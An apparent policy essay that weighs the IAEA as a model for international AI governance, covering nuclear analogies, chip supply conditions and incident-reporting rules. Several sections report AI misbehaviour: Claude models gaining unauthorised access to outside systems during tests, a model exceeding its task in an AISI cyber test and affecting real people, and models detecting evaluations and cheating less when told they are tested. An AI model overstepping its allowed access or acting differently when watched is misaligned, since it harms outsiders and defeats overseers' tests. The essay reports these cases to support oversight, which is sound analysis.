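*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They address early control of a new technology, rivalry between states, the design of international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. The works on domestic safety are the most optimistic, and some propose that AI developers prove in advance that risks stay below a set threshold, as nuclear operators must. The works on international institutions are more doubtful, and most of those that discuss an IAEA for AI stress its limits. They argue that software is harder to monitor than uranium, that AI develops faster than institutions, and that private companies lead the field. They also argue that there is no agreement on the danger of AI like the one on nuclear weapons after Hiroshima, and that the IAEA itself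 struggles to enforce its rules.

Hatz argues that the comparison is useful even where the technologies differ. It gives researchers a vocabulary for strategic rivalry, helps them avoid repeating past mistakes, and makes ambitious ideas easier to discuss. One such mistake was the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have put all dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. According to one account she cites, the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve the American lead.

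Her selection favours this conclusion. She left out works that discuss the analogy but don't examine a nuclear case closely or make recommendations for AI, which probably excluded many of the short articles that reject the comparison. The works she reviews also give little attention to norms. Authors turn to norms, openness and expert communities mainly where they think formal verification would fail. The IAEA's transport rules suggest that norms could play a larger role, since the rules became law nearly everywhere without the Agency inspecting any carriers.

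*Towards an international regulatory framework for AI safety* (Cha, 2024) takes the Agency's safety regulation as its precedent. According to Hatz, Cha also accepts that software is hard to monitor and that companies dominate AI, whereas states controlled early nuclear technology. Both are bigger obstacles to inspecting AI than to writing safety standards for it.

Law and Ho (2023), in *Can a dual mandate be a model for the global governance of AI?*, examine the Agency's dual task of promoting and controlling nuclear technology. Developing countries accepted controls partly because they came with practical help, and an AI body could offer the same bargain. But help can also spread dangerous capabilities. Law and Ho cite a 2014 study by Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow, which found that countries receiving Agency help related to the nuclear fuel cycle were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons.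 An AI body could avoid much of this risk by training regulators and evaluators instead of providing powerful models.

The most detailed comparison is Krawec's *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (2026), in which she looks for AI equivalents of 24 tools that Agency staff use to evaluate a state's nuclear programme. The staff compare what the government declares with what inspectors find and with information from elsewhere, so that a false statement in one place conflicts with evidence in another. Krawec thinks a public database of published information about AI would be the easiest tool to copy, because researchers could build it without anyone's permission. Voluntary reporting by companies, including reports of incidents, comes next. An itemised list of the hardware in every data centre comes last because it would need an authority able to demand it. The ratings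 are her own judgement, but the order is convincing, and it puts the tools that need no inspector first.

### Agreement on the danger

When states founded the IAEA, people already knew what a nuclear weapon could do. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, points out that experts still disagree about whether, when and how advanced AI might threaten global security. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI*, saw no hard evidence of a catastrophic risk from AI and thought that talk of one distracted people from harm AI was already doing, for instance to ethnic minorities.

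Belfield replied that testing would produce the missing evidence, and it has produced some. Besides the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic found four cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’: Türk* (2026) reports that the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, then called self-regulation by companies "nowhere near sufficient". President Trump has dismissed such fears, so the disagreement continues.

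Governments can adopt a modest norm while still disagreeing about how dangerous AI is. They adopted the nuclear transport rules because they agreed that a leaking package was bad, whatever they thought of nuclear power. Someone who fears that AI could cause human extinction and someone who fears that it could make a hospital's computers fail can both want companies to report serious incidents. A rule that stopped companies from training more powerful models would need far wider agreement on the danger.

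Some critics think governments will act only after a disaster. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) concludes that rapid progress may become politically feasible only in a crisis. Chesterman largely agrees, though he cites the 1987 Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer as an example of swift action. The nuclear record suggests that a crisis is not enough. Fukushima led only to a non-binding declaration. When the discoveries in Iraq led to the Additional Protocol, the Agency's staff had a plan ready for it. It would therefore help if supporters of AI norms drafted texts before the next accident. They had no agreed text on incidents when the Hugging Face breach became public.

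### Practice settled enough to codify

The IAEA mostly writes down what competent regulators already do. Its test for a transport cask works because steel behaves the same way at a test site as in a road accident. Developers cannot assume that an AI model will behave the same way in a test as in use. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls it evaluation awareness when a model recognises a test and changes its behaviour as a result. Alignment evaluations examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend, rather than what it is able to do. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in such an evaluation.

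The figure does not measure how often suspicion changed what the model did. Anthropic's own measurements come closer. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the company's reviewers concluded that awareness of being tested had shaped a choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43 per cent of audit transcripts, up from 36 per cent for the earlier Opus 5.5. The post criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of the effect's size, or of whether it made the model look better or worse.

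A small outside experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can greatly change its behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Fable 5.2, the generally available version of the same model, a task designed to tempt it to cheat. It cheated in 34 per cent of attempts. After peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a test of behaviour, the rate fell to 7 per cent. With the same line, the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. The experiment took a couple of days and used a single artificial task, and peralice calls the result very tentative.

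Evaluation awareness makes passing a test much weaker evidence than failing one. A model that misbehaves when it suspects a test would probably also misbehave elsewhere, but one that behaves well may do so because it suspects a test. If a legislature copied a pass mark for alignment into law, a developer could comply with a model that behaved well only when tested. Tests of dangerous capabilities are somewhat less affected, because a model cannot fake an ability it lacks, though it might hide one it has.

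A standard could still govern how developers test and what they disclose. It could require them to record how often a model appeared to detect that it was being tested, repeat the test in a more realistic setting, and publish the difference in results. AISI has built a tool that imitates the environments in which people use models, which would help with the repeat tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* recommends relying less on tests before release and more on gradual release, live monitoring and incident handling. This is sensible, but AISI's December report found that several properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening.

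Practice is more settled on how to keep a test from harming outsiders. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains how the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests after an accident of its own. Before resuming most of its work, the institute restricted internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and reconsidered their design. It published the changes partly to help others who do similar work. This kind of material would be familiar to an IAEA committee, which could turn much of it into a safety guide.

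### Chips as a condition of supply

Many countries accepted the Agency's guidelines on guarding nuclear material because exporters made acceptance a condition of sale. The nearest equivalent in AI is the supply of advanced chips. Belfield proposes an agreement under which members would export large quantities of the best chips only to countries that meet his agency's standards. He points out that many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas each item on the nuclear suppliers' control list has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

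*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (Horowitz and Kahn, AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that AI has no equivalent of plutonium or enriched uranium. Smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips to China, and Chinese companies may eventually learn to make their own. Better algorithms can replace some computing power, and people can copy a trained model indefinitely.

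These are strong objections to a plan for keeping AI away from a country altogether, but a promoter of norms doesn't need to cut off access completely. A company that can buy chips openly if it agrees to report incidents will usually do so rather than turn to smugglers. Chips are even better suited to this approach than research reactor fuel, which can last for decades, because chips go out of date within a few years and the buyer has to come back for more.

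The difficulty is political, because the United States has most of the leverage over chips and most of the companies the norm would bind are American. Its government would have to impose a condition on its own industry while opposing global rules. Chesterman notes that the Trump administration declined to enforce its predecessor's broadest rule on AI exports, though it kept controls on advanced chips. The United States already denies China the best chips, so a condition would influence Chinese developers only if it came with an offer to sell. Belfield expects importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates to resent the arrangement. Their complaint would resemble the one about equal rights under Article IV that defeated ElBaradei's fuel plan.

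### Private companies and slow committees

Governments run the IAEA, but companies make most of the important decisions about frontier AI. Chesterman sees this problem in the Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in 2024. In it, governments committed to making their digital laws comply with international law, but only called on technology companies to respect human rights.

Nuclear norms also have to reach private companies, including airlines, hospitals and the owner of the Fukushima plant. They do so through national law, and AI norms could too. Belfield expects international rules for frontier AI to concern only five to ten large companies, far fewer than the carriers that handle radioactive cargo. A more serious difference is that the Agency's committees consist largely of officials who regulate reactors or radiation for a living, while few governments employ anyone who can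 evaluate a frontier model. Until more governments do, the companies will know much more than the officials who review their proposals.

Speed is a problem too. The IAEA needs about three years to produce a set of requirements, and Belfield estimates that a new generation of frontier models appears every one to two years. A standard that named a particular test could be obsolete before anyone adopted it. Afina and Lewis suggest learning from the International Telecommunication Union, which regularly revises its radio regulations, but only at conferences held every three or four years.

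Nuclear diplomats did better when they put general duties in treaties and left the technical detail to guidance that experts could revise. A duty to report AI incidents need not change with each new model, although the list of reportable incidents might. A single body that controls the details can change them quickly, as AISI did when it revised its testing rules within two months of reporting its accident. Inspection rules would probably take longer to agree on. Belfield notes that the IAEA had existed for thirteen years before its members settled on a model inspection agreement.

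### The United States and China

Wasil's main objection is that an agency modelled on the IAEA would depend on the great powers to enforce its findings. His examples are the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which the American withdrawal badly weakened, and the case of Syria's chemical weapons, in which Russia used its position on the Security Council to protect Syria, its ally. Wasil still thinks an AI agreement could be worthwhile, because it would only have to last until researchers learned how to build advanced systems safely.

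Belfield thinks the most likely outcome is an agency of American allies without China. Such a group could agree faster and would control most of the chips. But it would leave out a critical state, and China could dismiss its standards as a way to preserve the American lead, much as the Soviet Union dismissed the Baruch Plan. According to Hatz, Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues think the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable and wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. They doubt a similar agreement on AI is likely until the major powers agree on what stability would mean.

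A narrower norm might be possible sooner. The Soviet Union accepted the 1986 convention on nuclear accidents, which called for prompt warning but did not regulate reactor design. In another work Hatz reviews, Jeffrey Ding studied American cooperation with Moscow and Beijing on nuclear safety and found that more complex technologies required more trust, because each side risked revealing secrets. A report of what an AI system did, and to whom, would reveal less than a joint test of the system.

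American policy is also less uniform than the speeches at the UN suggested. Chesterman writes that concerns about cybersecurity led the Trump administration to arrange government scrutiny of frontier models before release. Although this scrutiny is voluntary, it suggests that the American government accepts testing. But other countries cannot adopt the American method of scoring models as a standard because it is classified.

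### A promoter with nothing to sell

The IAEA has a mandate under its Statute to promote nuclear power, but it sells no reactors and makes no profit when members adopt one standard over another. The companies that promote AI norms do have a financial interest in which standards are adopted. Under OpenAI's 2023 plan, they would have written the first list of requirements.

AISI comes closest to filling the Agency's role. It has technical staff and no product, but it needs the companies' cooperation to see new models early. Its accident in 2026 also tested its independence, because AISI had its own conduct to explain. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes an exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond its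 task and affected real people and organisations.

AISI itself reported the accident in August. In October, AISI and Anthropic published separate investigations at the same time. This is the closest the field has come to international peer review, but it still falls short because AISI had run the test and Anthropic had built the model, so neither was an outsider. Even so, AISI was more open about its own role than the IAEA was in 2015 about its review mission to Japan.

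### Reporting incidents by four routes

The IAEA's methods could apply, for example, to the norm that developers must report serious incidents within a fixed time. Even this simple rule must define when the clock starts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company disclosed three incidents on 30 July after scanning about 141,000 transcripts. In August it found a fourth, which had happened in January. If the clock starts when a developer learns of an incident, as it does in the existing laws, reporting the January incident in August could still be on time. A company that never looked would have nothing to report. The rule therefore also needs to require developers to search for incidents.

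A reporting law must also specify who has to report, because one that binds only developers could miss an incident that someone else saw first. In Anthropic's four cases, a partner had built the tests, and a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. AISI's accident happened in a government laboratory.

**Incorporation** needs a short text that legislators can copy, with a definition of a serious incident, a reporting deadline, a duty to search for incidents and an office to receive the reports. Hatz mentions Alejandro Ortega's proposal that developers decide in advance which kinds of event count, but definitions would then differ between developers again. California, New York and the EU have already legislated, so much of the legal force exists, but there is no common text. Countries without an AI regulator could give the task to their cybersecurity agency, just as aviation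 authorities enforce the rules on radioactive cargo. Somebody would have to keep the text up to date, and laws would have to refer to the current edition, or they would become outdated, as American radiation limits have.

**Peer review** would check whether the reports are complete. A visiting team could search a sample of a company's records for incidents the company had missed, and return later to see what had changed. The team would need secure access, reviewers who do not work for a competitor, and the company's agreement to publish the findings. Anthropic's experience suggests that even preparing for outsiders helps, since its staff found the unscanned transcripts while assembling material to share with the evaluator METR.

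Pledges would be the quickest to set up. Companies and governments could write to a named office, promising to follow a specific text and giving a contact for urgent reports. The office would need to publish a list of signatories and ask them every year what they had reported. The *Global AI Observatory* proposed in *Soft Law in International AI Governance* could do this. Krawec thinks companies may report voluntarily in the hope of avoiding stricter laws. If so, the pledges would weaken once legislation was no longer a threat. Governments may also fail to follow through, as dozens did when they endorsed the code on radioactive sources without introducing the security rules it called for.

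**A condition of supply** would put the reporting duty into contracts for chips or rented computing power. Suppliers would need a right to check compliance, which American officials lack for much of the nuclear material their country has exported. Suppliers would also have to be willing to cut off customers, which is doubtful because the biggest cloud companies build frontier models themselves or have invested in companies that do. Governments could instead refuse to buy models from developers that do not report. Excluding developers from whole markets, as Aguirre wants, would be a stronger version of the same condition and would need legislation.

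Incorporation looks the most promising of these, because the jurisdictions with the most power over Western developers have already accepted the principle. It would have little effect on Chinese developers, for whom a pledge or a bilateral agreement to exchange warnings is more realistic.

### One agency or several bodies

The strongest critics of an IAEA for AI still want international standards. Horowitz and Kahn recommend learning from the US Food and Drug Administration, ICAO and the International Telecommunication Union. Afina and Lewis suggest a scientific panel like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, along with audits and the gradual release of new products. These proposals conflict much more with a plan for AI inspectors than with the IAEA's work on norms. ICAO was one of the bodies that made the IAEA's transport recommendations binding.

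Many scholars doubt that any single body will govern AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) expects a "regime complex", a set of overlapping institutions with none clearly in charge, and considers it essential to manage their differences. *Global AI Governance and the United Nations* advises the UN against creating a broad agency without a specific mandate, and considers technical standards and ethics more promising. Matthijs Maas, whose book Chesterman reviews, thinks overlapping bodies can experiment and learn from each other.

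Chesterman finds this too hopeful at a time when the legitimacy of international law may be at its lowest point. Elsewhere in the essay, he cites a 2024 UN estimate that only seven states had joined all seven main AI initiatives and at least a hundred had joined none. When initiatives overlap, a company or government can also choose the least demanding forum.

Several bodies have shared responsibility for nuclear safety for decades. A private commission recommends radiation limits, the operators' own association reviews plants, and separate UN bodies regulate shipments by air and sea. Much of their work is compatible because they copy from texts that the IAEA maintains. A scientific panel, government testers and several legislatures already work on AI, but they have no common text to copy.

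Maintaining a standard would not require a large agency. Belfield suggests a permanent secretariat for the AI summits, which could continue work between meetings and check whether companies had kept their promises. A small secretariat could also maintain a standard on incident reporting. Governments could set it up without a treaty, but they would have to agree on where to put it and who should pay. The United States would probably object if it looked like the start of a global regulator.
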